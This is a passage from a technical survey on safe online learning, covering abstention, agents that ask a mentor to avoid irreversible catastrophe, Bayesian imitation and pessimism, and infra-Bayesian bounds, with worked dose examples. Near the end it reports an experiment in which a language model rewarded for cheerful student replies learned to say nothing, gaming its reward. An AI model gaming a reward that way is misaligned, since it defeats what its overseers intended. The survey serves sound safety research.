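For cases in between, where the best hypothesis makes OPT mistakes, the excess is at most of order √(T^α × OPT × log N) + T^α log N. With α = 1/2 and a best hypothesis that errs 100 times in a million rounds, this is about 1,300, again ignoring logarithms, compared with about 1,000 if the best hypothesis never errs.

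### Which classes have few brackets

A finite VC dimension is not enough for these bounds. It guarantees that a finite number of brackets suffices for any given distribution and any ε, but for some classes of VC dimension 2 that number grows arbitrarily fast as ε shrinks. The number grows more slowly for many geometric classes. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, it is at most (d/ε)^O(d), and the regret bound depends on its logarithm, which grows only like d log(d/ε). Montasser also proves that combining simple classes keeps the number small enough to extend the guarantee to intersections of linear classifiers and to neural networks whose units output 0 or 1.

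These results concern the number of errors, but the algorithm as described isn't practical for such classes because it keeps a weight for every bracket. For linear classifiers in ten dimensions and a million rounds, the formula gives about 10⁷³ brackets if the hidden constant in the exponent is 1.

### When abstaining hides the label

If the learner sees labels only in rounds when it answers, it cannot update the weights when it abstains. In Montasser's second algorithm, the learner adds up the weights of the experts that abstain on the current input. If the total exceeds a cutoff, the learner abstains and leaves the weights unchanged. Otherwise it follows a random expert among those that answer. When the hypotheses are thresholds, with a million rounds and α = 1/3, the cutoff is about 4%.

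Here the learner competes with the stricter benchmark, which counts the best hypothesis's errors only in the rounds the learner answered. This benchmark can be much lower than the usual one, because difficult rounds in which the learner abstained no longer raise the number of errors it is allowed. The bound on excess mistakes keeps the same order, but the second term in the bound on wrongful abstentions rises from d_B log² T to d_B² log⁴ T. The main term still dominates in very long runs, but for a million rounds log⁴ T is about 36,000, which is more than the 10,000 from the main term.

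### The errors that remain

When no hypothesis is correct, the guarantee limits only regret. In the drug example, h_4 errs about 250,000 times in a million random rounds, so with α = 1/3 the learner may make about 260,000 mistakes, ignoring logarithms. Abstaining does not prevent these mistakes, because all eight doses have almost certainly appeared by the end of the first block, and from then on the two rules of every bracket must agree on all of them. Each expert is then one of the nine thresholds and never abstains. The learner abstains in the first 10,000 rounds, but in every later block it soon settles on h_4 and approves the toxic doses, even though it has seen them thousands of times with the correct label.

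The stricter benchmark for hidden labels changes little here, since the learner answers on doses 7 and 8 and h_4 is wrong on both.

An adversary can also raise the benchmark itself. If it injects 400,000 inputs and labels each one by a coin toss, even the best hypothesis in a simple class errs on nearly 200,000 of them. The usual guarantee allows the learner just as many mistakes, although it could have abstained on all of these inputs without penalty.

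## Asking a mentor in order to avoid catastrophe

Every guarantee so far concerns the number of errors, abstentions or queries. When some errors are irreparable, the danger of each error matters more than the number of errors. Plaut and colleagues model this with an agent that has to avoid catastrophe over a long run and can ask a mentor what to do.

### Surviving every round

In each of T rounds, the agent observes an input and either takes an action or queries the mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. When the agent queries, the mentor shows it an action and the agent takes it, so the payoff for that round is the payoff of the mentor's action.

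The agent never observes payoffs, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and gets home safely still doesn't know whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

The mentor may be imperfect, and the agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. If the mentor's risk is one in ten million per round, it has about a 90% chance of surviving a million rounds, and an agent with a regret of one percentage point has about an 89% chance. If the mentor's risk is one in 100,000, its chance is below 0.01%, so every agent has low regret. In their 2025 conference presentation, Plaut and colleagues compare the logarithms of the two probabilities instead, so that their ratio matters even when both are small. They expect high-stakes applications to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be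 better to avoid applications that don't.

Even if the regret per round goes to zero, catastrophe can be nearly certain. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a risk of 1/√T in each of T rounds. With a million rounds, the risk is 0.1% per round, but the chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−1,000). Even a risk of 1/T per round leaves a survival chance of about 37%, however large T is. The risk per round has to shrink faster than 1/T for the total risk to go to zero.

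The total risk shrinks as the run length T grows, because the agent knows T in advance and is more careful when T is larger. Within any one run, the total never decreases, because risks only accumulate.

### Transferring an answer to similar cases

An agent that wants to become self-sufficient has to reuse the mentor's answers on similar inputs. Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, such as n measurements taken from a patient. Let m(x) be the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, y) the payoff of action y on that input. Plaut and colleagues assume that for some constant L, any two inputs x and x′ satisfy

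|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Local generalization means that if the agent copies what the mentor did on a similar input, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

For example, suppose a dose can be any number from 0 to 1, the mentor approves doses between 0.4 and 0.8, and L is 1. Approving a dose of 0.85 then adds a risk of at most 5%, because the mentor approves 0.8. If a dose of 0.81 kills half of all patients, L has to be at least 50. If every dose above 0.8 is equally deadly, no finite L is large enough. The assumption therefore requires that choosing the wrong action be almost harmless close to any point where the mentor switches from one action to another.

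Whether a small change in the input can make the risk jump depends on how one describes the inputs. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* argues that if the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description or L. It only has to measure how far the current input is from the nearest relevant query.

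### Why similarity alone is not enough

Local generalization alone does not make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning that it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], and even if the agent knows L and all the inputs beforehand.

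The proof divides the interval into f equal sections, and a coin toss determines which of two actions is safe in each. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other action's payoff is 1 at the section's edges and falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without breaking local generalization. The agent therefore learns nothing about the other sections from a query in one, and can only guess in sections where it has not asked.

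The number of sections has to be chosen with care. With T sections, a wrong action has a payoff of at least 1 − L/(2T). An agent that is wrong in every round still survives with a probability of at least about

(1 − L/(2T))^T ≈ e^(−L/2),

which is 61% for L = 1. With fewer sections, each mistake is more dangerous, but if there are too few, the agent can query them all. The proof uses about √(QT) sections, where Q is the number of queries. If Q grows more slowly than T, this is eventually far more than Q and far less than T.

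With a million rounds and 100 queries, there are about f = 10,000 sections, and the agent has to guess in at least 99% of them. Half of the guesses are wrong, and each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of L/(4f) across a section, or 1/40,000 for L = 1. Over 990,000 rounds, these risks add up to about 12.4, so the agent survives with probability e^(−12.4), or about four in a million.

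### Why a simple mentor is not enough either

The mentor's policy in this proof can be arbitrarily complicated, since it may switch actions at every section. Plaut and colleagues also consider a case with a very simple mentor but no local generalization. The mentor takes action 1 inside one interval and action 0 elsewhere, so its policy comes from a class of VC dimension 2. The payoff is 1 if the agent does what the mentor would do and 0 otherwise, so a single mistake is catastrophic.

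The adversary again divides the line into sections and hides the mentor's interval in one of them. Suppose the agent has a million rounds and 1,000 queries, and there are about 31,600 sections. Its queries find the right section with a probability of at most about 3%. If they miss it, the agent can take action 0 wherever it hasn't asked, but about 32 inputs fall in the hidden section, and taking action 0 on the first of them is fatal. The agent can also try action 1 in some section, but almost certainly the wrong one. As T grows, the regret again tends to 1 for any agent whose share of queries tends to zero.

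An agent that asks rarely therefore cannot guarantee that it will make no mistakes, even if it knows that the mentor's policy is an interval and the inputs are random. It therefore cannot meet the KWIK requirement that every answer be accurate. Local generalization solves the problem by limiting the harm from exceptions the agent has not found. If the mentor acts differently only in an interval of width 1/31,600, a mistake there adds at most L/63,200 to the risk, because every point in the interval is within half its width of a point where the mentor takes the usual action.

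### An algorithm with two safeguards

With both assumptions, the problem becomes solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that the agent knows and that is learnable in the ordinary sense, so either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. Inputs are smooth if the adversary picks a distribution for each input rather than the input itself, and no region is more than 1/σ times as likely under that distribution as under the uniform one.

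The agent first replaces the class with a finite list of policies, called a cover, that contains a close match for every policy in the class. The rest depends on a number ε. In each round, the agent does the following:

- With probability p = 1/√(εT), it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy on the list that disagrees with the answer.
- Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and looks up that policy's action. If the mentor took the same action on an earlier queried input within a distance of ε^(1/n), the agent takes it too. If there is no such input, the agent queries.

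The random choice uses Hedge, the weighted vote of ordinary online learning, except that here it learns only from random queries. The distance check tests whether an input is unfamiliar. It compares the input only with earlier inputs that had the same action, because the mentor's refusal to approve a dose of 0.849 is no reason to approve 0.85.

Hedge limits how often the proposed action differs from the mentor's. For a list of N policies, a result of Matteo Russo and colleagues bounds the expected number of disagreements by those of the best policy on the list plus

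2 ln N / p² = 2εT ln N.

Since the mentor's policy is in the class, the best policy on the list disagrees with it rarely or never.

The distance check limits the added risk of each disagreement to L × ε^(1/n), because when the agent takes a wrong action, the mentor has taken the same action in a situation within distance ε^(1/n) of the current one. Total regret is at most the sum of these added risks, and so at most L × ε^(1/n) times the number of disagreements.

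The agent makes about √(T/ε) random queries. The distance check triggers others. Among those where the proposed action is right, any two inputs with the same mentor action must be at least ε^(1/n) apart, so only about 1/ε of them fit into a bounded space. When the proposed action is wrong, the agent may query right next to an earlier query, but this can happen at most once per disagreement.

The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on them. The regret bound therefore holds simultaneously for all payoff functions that satisfy local generalization.

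### What the guarantee costs

Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)). The regret is then at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T and the number of queries at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to factors that depend on L, the class, the smoothness and the spread of the inputs. (For smooth inputs, the proof gives a slightly higher power of log T.) For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this means:

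| Dimensions n | Share of rounds queried | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

With ten dimensions, the agent would need about 10⁴² rounds before the share of queries fell to 10%, because covering a high-dimensional space with closely spaced points takes so many queries.

The constants and logarithms also matter. With n = 1, L = 1 and a class of Littlestone dimension 1, the proof allows about 3,000 disagreements in a million rounds. Each adds a risk of up to 0.0001, so the bound on regret is 30% rather than 1%. For 10¹² rounds, the bound is about 0.6%, and the agent queries in about 1% of rounds.

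The algorithm must also keep a weight for every policy in the cover. For a class of VC dimension d, the cover can contain up to (41/ε)^d policies. With d = 3 and ε = 0.0001, that is about 7 × 10¹⁶. If there are more than two actions, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm per action to predict whether the mentor would take it. This multiplies both bounds by the number of actions.

### When the mentor's policy is not in the class

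The class has to contain the mentor's policy, but not a correct description of the world. Neither the agent nor the mentor needs to know what causes catastrophes. This assumption is weaker than those of most earlier sections, but it is still strong if the mentor is, say, an experienced doctor, whose decisions are unlikely to exactly follow any rule in a class simple enough to learn.

Suppose the mentor approves only doses 4, 5 and 6 in the eight-point example, and the agent's class contains only the nine thresholds. The best threshold, h_4, also approves doses 7 and 8, which are toxic, so Hedge soon proposes to approve them nearly every time. But the doses are one unit apart, and in a run of a million rounds the distance check allows a gap of only 0.0001, so the agent approves a dose only if the mentor has already approved that same dose. The mentor never approves 7 or 8, so the agent asks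 for help each time Hedge proposes to approve one of them.

The agent makes no errors, whereas the selective classifier LESS and Montasser's learner both end up approving the toxic doses. But however long the run is, the agent keeps querying the mentor in about a third of all rounds. It queries whenever the dose is 7 or 8, and at random in a tenth of the other rounds. The querying continues because Hedge cannot find a threshold that rejects only 7 and 8, and the agent does not reuse the mentor's refusals to correct it.

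When doses are continuous, the agent makes some mistakes. If the mentor approves doses from 0.4 to 0.8 and the agent's best threshold approves everything above 0.4, the agent asks about nearly all doses above 0.8. It wrongly approves only doses between 0.8 and 0.8001, where local generalization makes approval nearly harmless.

The general bound is much worse, because the mentor's policy may have many exceptions that are narrower than the distance check can detect. In the proof, the limit on the danger of a single mistake, L × ε^(1/n), still holds because it does not depend on the policy class. But the limit on the number of disagreements includes those between the mentor and the best policy in the class. If that policy differs from the mentor on a fixed share of inputs, this limit grows in proportion to T.

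With 250,000 disagreements in a million rounds, L = 1 and an added risk of up to 0.0001 for each disagreement, the bound on regret is 25, which guarantees nothing because regret can never exceed 1. To lower the bound to 1%, the agent would have to cut the allowed distance to 4 × 10⁻⁸. Even in one dimension, covering the interval from 0 to 1 that finely takes about 25 million queries, or 25 times the number of rounds. The formula for the probability of a random query also gives a value above 1, so the agent would ask in every round.

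The same problem arises for any T and n. If the number of disagreements is proportional to T, the allowed distance must shrink faster than 1/T to offset them, and the upper bound on queries then grows faster than T^n. The existing proof gives this bound when the mentor is outside the class, but another algorithm, or a better analysis of this one, could do better.

### Doing without a class in one dimension

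Plaut and colleagues have a second algorithm, for inputs on a line, that needs no policy class. It divides the line into buckets of length 1/g. The first time an input falls in a bucket, the algorithm queries the mentor, and it repeats the answer for later inputs in that bucket. After T/g rounds, it splits the bucket in half and queries again in any half that doesn't yet contain a query.

Suppose the mentor's policy divides the line into K segments with one action each. The agent can only make mistakes in buckets that contain a boundary between two segments, because elsewhere a single answer is right for the whole bucket. Around each boundary, it makes at most T/g mistakes, with an added risk of at most L/g each, before it splits the bucket. After each split the same number of mistakes is possible, but with half the risk. The risks around one boundary therefore add up to at most

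(LT/g²) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2LT/g²,

and the total regret is at most 2LKT/g². The number of queries is at most 5g if the inputs lie between 0 and 1.

When the mentor approves doses from 0.4 to 0.8, K is 3. If T is one million rounds, L = 1 and g = T^(3/4) (about 31,600), the regret is at most 0.6% and the agent queries the mentor in at most 16% of rounds. These bounds include all constants and hold even if an adversary chooses every input. The agent doesn't need to know L or K, and the bounds don't depend on whether thresholds, intervals or any other hypotheses describe the mentor correctly.

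Although thresholds on a continuous line cannot be learned against an adversary in ordinary online learning, they are easy to learn here because they have only two segments. The adversary can still keep presenting inputs close to the boundary, but local generalization makes mistakes there nearly harmless. The proof covers only one dimension. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is enough in general when an adversary chooses the inputs.

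### When actions change what comes next

In the model so far, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs, and the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. A robot also has to do its work, and each action affects the situations it meets later. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Plaut and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to perform well in such a process with few queries if some actions are irreversible and it can never start again.

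*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which Plaut and Russell wrote with Hanlin Zhu and Juan Liévano-Karim, proves that it can. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would collect minus the total the agent collects, when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. If the mentor would go to Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's regret grows every round. Earlier results with a mentor covered only finitely many states, so the agent could eventually ask about each one, but the new result allows infinitely many.

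The algorithm is almost the same as before, with random queries, a weighted vote and a distance check. The main new idea is in the proof. Because the regret bound holds for all suitable payoff functions at once, we can choose payoffs unrelated to catastrophe. Let the payoff of an action be the probability that the next state belongs to some set of states. If R is the bound on the total regret in the catastrophe model, then at any time the agent's probability of being in that set is at most R below the mentor's.

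This is true for every set of states, so the agent is nearly as likely as the mentor to be in good states. With rewards between 0 and 1, it loses at most R per round by being in worse states, and at most another R over the whole run by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. The total regret is therefore at most (T + 1) × R, so the average regret per round tends to zero if R does.

The resulting bounds on regret and queries are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, both are about 32,000 for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10. Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko found the same exponent for regret in 2012, for agents that learn without a mentor in processes where every error is recoverable. Irreversible errors therefore don't make the exponent worse if the agent can ask for help.

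The paper also improves the trade-off in the original catastrophe model. If the agent queries at random in a share p of rounds, the new bound on disagreements grows like 1/p, rather than 1/p² as before. For n = 1 and a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the new general bound allows a regret of about 1% with about 10,000 queries, while the earlier algorithm needed about 100,000.

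This improvement assumes that the class contains the mentor's policy. Without that assumption, standard algorithms that see every label guarantee regret of order √T. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* notes that this is too large for the last step of the proof, which multiplies the regret in the catastrophe model by about T. The paper keeps the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class, and it also keeps local generalization, now for the probabilities of the next state. The mentor may still be imperfect, in which case the agent learns to do about as well as the mentor, but not necessarily better.

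*Learning When Not to Learn*, a later paper that Plaut co-wrote, removes the mentor instead, because a capable one may be too expensive or unavailable. The agent can abstain from acting when an input looks unfamiliar. This protects it from irreparable harm, but nobody then shows it what it should have done.

### Deciding when to ask in practice

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use. Building the cover takes a lot of computation, and the agent must measure distances between situations perfectly. For a robot or a medical system, this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. The agent also starts with no data, so it has to explore the whole space by asking. The paper suggests that a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of queries considerably.

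Experimental work uses simpler signals to decide when to ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) lets a trained reinforcement-learning agent request help. It studies goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in new situations. When the agent asks, an expert's action replaces its own for one time step, as in the model of Plaut and colleagues. The decision to ask requires no further training, whereas earlier methods trained agents to recognise unfamiliar situations or treated asking as another action with a penalty.

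*YRC-Bench* (2025) tests how well agents decide when to hand control to an expert. Its tasks range from simple grid worlds and video games to robotic manipulation with camera images and instructions in everyday language. Other trained agents serve as the experts, which makes the tests easy to run and repeat. Some of its baseline methods hand over control when the agent's probabilities are spread across many actions or when the two most likely actions have similar probabilities.

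Such methods measure how sure the agent is, whereas the distance check measures how close the mentor's relevant answers are. Once nearly all the weight is on h_4, the agent could approve dose 8 under a confidence test but must ask under the distance check.

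## Asking for help under a Bayesian prior

The distance check works only if the agent can measure how similar two situations are. A Bayesian agent doesn't need such a measure. It starts with a prior, which gives a positive weight to every model of the world or of the mentor that it considers possible, with the weights summing to 1. After each observation, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. The agent asks for help when models that still have a fair amount of weight disagree about something important.

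### Imitating a mentor

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study an agent that tries to act as its mentor would. In earlier theory, the agent could practise in an environment that restarts. In their setting, the environment never restarts, the mentor may act partly at random, and the behaviour of both the mentor and the environment may depend on everything that has happened so far.

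The agent ranks its models of the mentor by posterior weight. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. Suppose the top set contains two models. One predicts that the mentor will approve a dose with probability 90% and refuse it with probability 10%, and the other predicts 20% and 80%. The agent then approves with probability 20%, refuses with probability 10% and asks with probability 70%.

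As long as the top set contains the true model, the agent is never more likely to take an action on its own than the mentor is to take that action. So it never does anything the mentor would never do.

Cohen and colleagues simulated an assistant that learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million models of the human it was imitating, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

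### What the prior weight buys

The guarantee depends on w, the prior weight of the true model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) restate the central fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior weight never falls below δw. This holds because the inverse of that weight does not rise on average. They compare the inverse to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a one in ten chance of ever rising tenfold, people could make money on average by buying and waiting. Setting δ = α/w shows that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

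A calculation with two models shows how this works. Suppose a mentor orders a blood test for a random half of all patients, as a spot check. The true model has prior weight w. The only other model, with weight 1 − w, predicts that the mentor never orders the test. Each time the agent asks and the mentor happens not to order a test, the true model loses half its weight relative to the other. A single test rules out the false model for good. If the true model drops out of the top set before that, the agent never orders a test and never asks again. For α = 0.001, the results are:

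| Prior weight of the truth | Answers in a row without a test before it drops out | Probability of this | Limit from the theorem, α/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.8% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 6% | 10% |
| 0.002 | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| below 0.001 | 0 | 100% | none |

A small enough α restores the guarantee whenever the prior weight w on the truth is positive, but no α does when w is zero. The guarantee therefore requires positive prior weight on the truth, just as the version-space guarantee required realizability.

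A smaller α also means more queries. Cohen and colleagues prove that if θ is the probability of a query in each round, the expected sum of θ³ over an infinite run is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The number of queries in T rounds can therefore grow no faster than T^(2/3). To keep the failure probability below δ, the designer must set α to δw, so the bound on the sum of θ³ grows roughly like 1/(δ³w⁴). With two actions and δ = 1%, the bound is about 5 × 10¹¹ for w = 0.1 and about 5 × 10¹⁵ for w = 0.01. Since θ³ is at most 1 in each round, even the smaller bound does not limit querying in the first 500 billion rounds. The bound may be much larger than necessary. In the restaurant simulation, with equal prior weights, the same formula gives about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

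A further theorem covers bad events that are possible but unlikely under the mentor. If such an event has probability p when the mentor acts throughout t rounds, and S is the bound on queries above, then for very small p its probability under the agent is at most roughly

t²S / (ln(1/p))³,

plus the α/w chance that the true model drops out. The bound tends to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. For a million rounds and w = 0.1, it falls below 1 only when p is less than about e^(−80,000,000). In practice, the strong part of the guarantee is the one about actions the mentor would never take.

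### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that pursues reward, unlike an imitator, and may come to outperform its mentor. The agent keeps one posterior over models of the world and another over models of the mentor. In each round, it takes the most probable world models until their combined posterior probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

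Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so the mentor has to show it what is possible. The agent draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its posteriors and calculates how much reward that mentor would collect in that world. It lets the mentor act if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking tends to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but they do not bound how long this takes.

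Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened, such as an explosion. Suppose the agent's class contains the true world and a twin that is identical until the first explosion but gives zero reward forever afterwards. Before an explosion, no observation can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If the twin is among the worlds the agent plans for, any action that causes an explosion has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else, or lets the mentor act if every option is worth zero. With probability at least

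1 − (1 − β) / (prior weight of the twin),

the agent never causes the first explosion. If the twin has a prior weight of 0.001, a failure probability of 1% requires β = 99.999%. If the weight is one in a million, β must be 99.999999%. If the twin is missing from the class, the theorem gives no protection for any β below 1.

The designers don't have to define an explosion, or even think of one. The class only has to contain a twin for every event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented disaster of a given complexity will also avoid equally complex unprecedented successes, unless the mentor brings them about first.

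### Delegating to avoid traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) bounds the regret of an agent that can hand a decision to an advisor. The paper starts with two possible worlds. In one, action *a* earns a reward of 1 each round, while action *b* leads to a trap, a state in which the reward is zero forever. In the other, *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent without help has to guess, and in at least one of the worlds it ends up in the trap with probability at least 1/2.

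The advisor must never enter a trap and must take an optimal action with probability more than ε in every state. It can be far from optimal most of the time, but the agent's regret is still measured against the best possible policy. The agent has a list of N hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor, and gives them equal prior weight. At regular intervals it samples a hypothesis from the posterior and follows its best policy. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise it delegates. In the example, only one hypothesis allows the advisor to take a, so the agent delegates once and learns which world it is in from the advisor's action.

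To avoid asking about every remote possibility, the agent discards hypotheses whose posterior falls below a cutoff η. This may remove the true hypothesis, so the regret bound includes a term proportional to ηN. The true hypothesis has prior weight 1/N, so ηN is again the cutoff divided by that weight. With two hypotheses, a cutoff of 1% gives an ηN of 2%, but with a thousand hypotheses the cutoff must be 0.002% to give the same value. If the list of hypotheses contains only the first world and the second is the real one, the agent takes action a without asking and never leaves the trap.

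Let H be the number of rounds over which the agent effectively plans. For the best choice of η and large enough H, Kosoy proves that the average regret per round is at most of order

(N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + number of actions) × (τ + 1) / H)^(1/4),

where τ measures the harm from errors that are not fatal. The number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). Planning 10,000 times as far ahead therefore reduces the regret bound tenfold, at the price of ten times as many delegations. But ten times as many hypotheses require a horizon about a million times as long for the same regret. The result covers only finitely many states, actions and hypotheses.

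### Can a prior include everything?

Defenders of the assumption usually argue that the prior can be extremely broad. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every world that a computer program can simulate, however long the program takes, and consider the assumption innocuous for this class. Each additional bit in a program halves its weight. Such a prior would solve the drug example, since a very short program can approve doses 4, 5 and 6 and no others.

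The weights can be tiny, however. If the shortest program for the true mentor has 1,000 bits, w is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the bound on queries exceeds 10^1,200. Both papers propose letting the mentor act alone at first and then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If each demonstration rules out half of the remaining weight on wrong hypotheses, 20 demonstrations raise the weight of the truth from one in a million to about one half, but no number of demonstrations can raise a weight of zero.

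In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, an agent with no mentor chose among ten options and had to avoid those that might explode. A safeguard blocked an option if any hypothesis in the top set gave it too high a risk. There were 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so a failure probability of 1% requires α to be below about 0.00001. The safeguard blocked almost everything when α was close to zero, and explosions were frequent when α was close to 1.

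A broad prior can be dangerous if the agent averages over its models instead of taking the minimum. An open-minded imitator has to give some probability to actions the mentor would never take, because it has not seen enough to rule them out. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a second agent can exploit this when it maximises reward while staying close to the imitator's predictions. They trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for cheerful replies from a simulated student and limiting how far it could depart from an ordinary text predictor. The model learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral. Staying close to the pessimistic imitator would rule out anything the mentor would never do, but nobody knew how to approximate that imitator efficiently.

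The main objection is that no computer can calculate the posterior over all programs, and any practical substitute leaves most of them out. Restricting the prior to fast programs makes the posterior computable, but a human mentor may not behave like any of those programs. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computational model of a mentor will always differ somewhat from the real one. The 2024 paper discusses replacing the top set with a handful of trained models, but expresses reluctance to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

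In the drug example, suppose the agent's models are the nine thresholds, each assumed to be wrong at random a quarter of the time. The mentor, who approves only doses 4, 5 and 6, first demonstrates on 1,000 random doses. Each extra error divides a threshold's weight by three, so the runners-up typically end with about 10⁻⁶⁰ of h_4's weight. Even with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the top set then contains only h_4. The agent approves dose 8 three times out of four and never asks. The enumeration algorithm failed in the same way, but this agent has seen the mentor refuse dose 8 more than a hundred times. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent random data, the posterior generally settles on whichever models in the class are closest to the truth, however far from it they are.

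More computing power does not fully solve the problem if the world contains other agents. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume the other's strategy comes from some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it. In that case, if Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's has to be outside it, so Alice's assumption about Bob is false. Finding a natural and general class that avoids this is called the grain of truth problem, which remains open despite some progress.

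### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether partial theories could replace a complete correct model. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, uses partial theories. A hypothesis need not give every outcome a definite probability. It can be a set of probability distributions, from which an adversary may choose a different one each round. According to Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026), the agent averages over possibilities where it has grounds for assigning probabilities and plans for the worst case where it doesn't.

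For the drug example, one such hypothesis is that doses 1 to 3 are useless, doses 4 to 6 are safe and effective, and doses 7 and 8 could do anything. This hypothesis is true, and an agent that believes it will refuse doses 7 and 8. But the hypothesis has to be in the class, just as the learner of Cortes and colleagues needed a suitable rejector on its list. If the class contains only the thresholds, the agent is no better off than before.

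*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved the first regret bounds of this kind for bandit problems. The benchmark is the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures between 40% and 90%, depending on factors that no hypothesis describes. The learner then only has to cure close to 60% on average, even if the second treatment happens to cure 90% throughout. If the class also contains the more precise hypothesis that the second treatment cures 90%, and this is also true, the learner has to cure close to 90%.

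Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended this to a general theory that determines which classes allow regret to grow like a power of T with exponent below 1. The theory covers episodic reinforcement learning. In one example, a household robot has precise hypotheses about how objects move and much looser ones about what people do. The algorithms are not computationally efficient.

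In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient algorithm, for a special case in which unknown linear equations restrict the average outcome of each action. Its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. They also proved that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for those is very unlikely.

A simpler version of their method, with regret of order T^(2/3), shows how such a learner works. The learner keeps a set of outcomes it considers possible, which is deliberately too small at first. It picks the action whose worst outcome in that set is best, repeats it for many rounds, and enlarges the set if the average result falls outside it. The learner therefore tries an action until experience shows how bad the results can be, which would be fatal if there were traps. None of these bounds covers irreversible errors over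 a single unbroken run, or an agent that can ask a mentor.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. It had lower worst-case regret than conventional agents in a problem where some probabilities were unknowable. However, it handles only problems that have finitely many outcomes and in which actions do not affect later situations.

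## Abstention in language models: calibrated thresholds and measured behaviour

A Bayesian agent's guarantee depends on having the truth among its models. Nobody knows whether any setting of a language model's parameters would answer every question correctly. For very simple models, one can prove that no setting does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. If it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it can use only the words "out of" in both cases. It therefore cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and it errs at least half the time.

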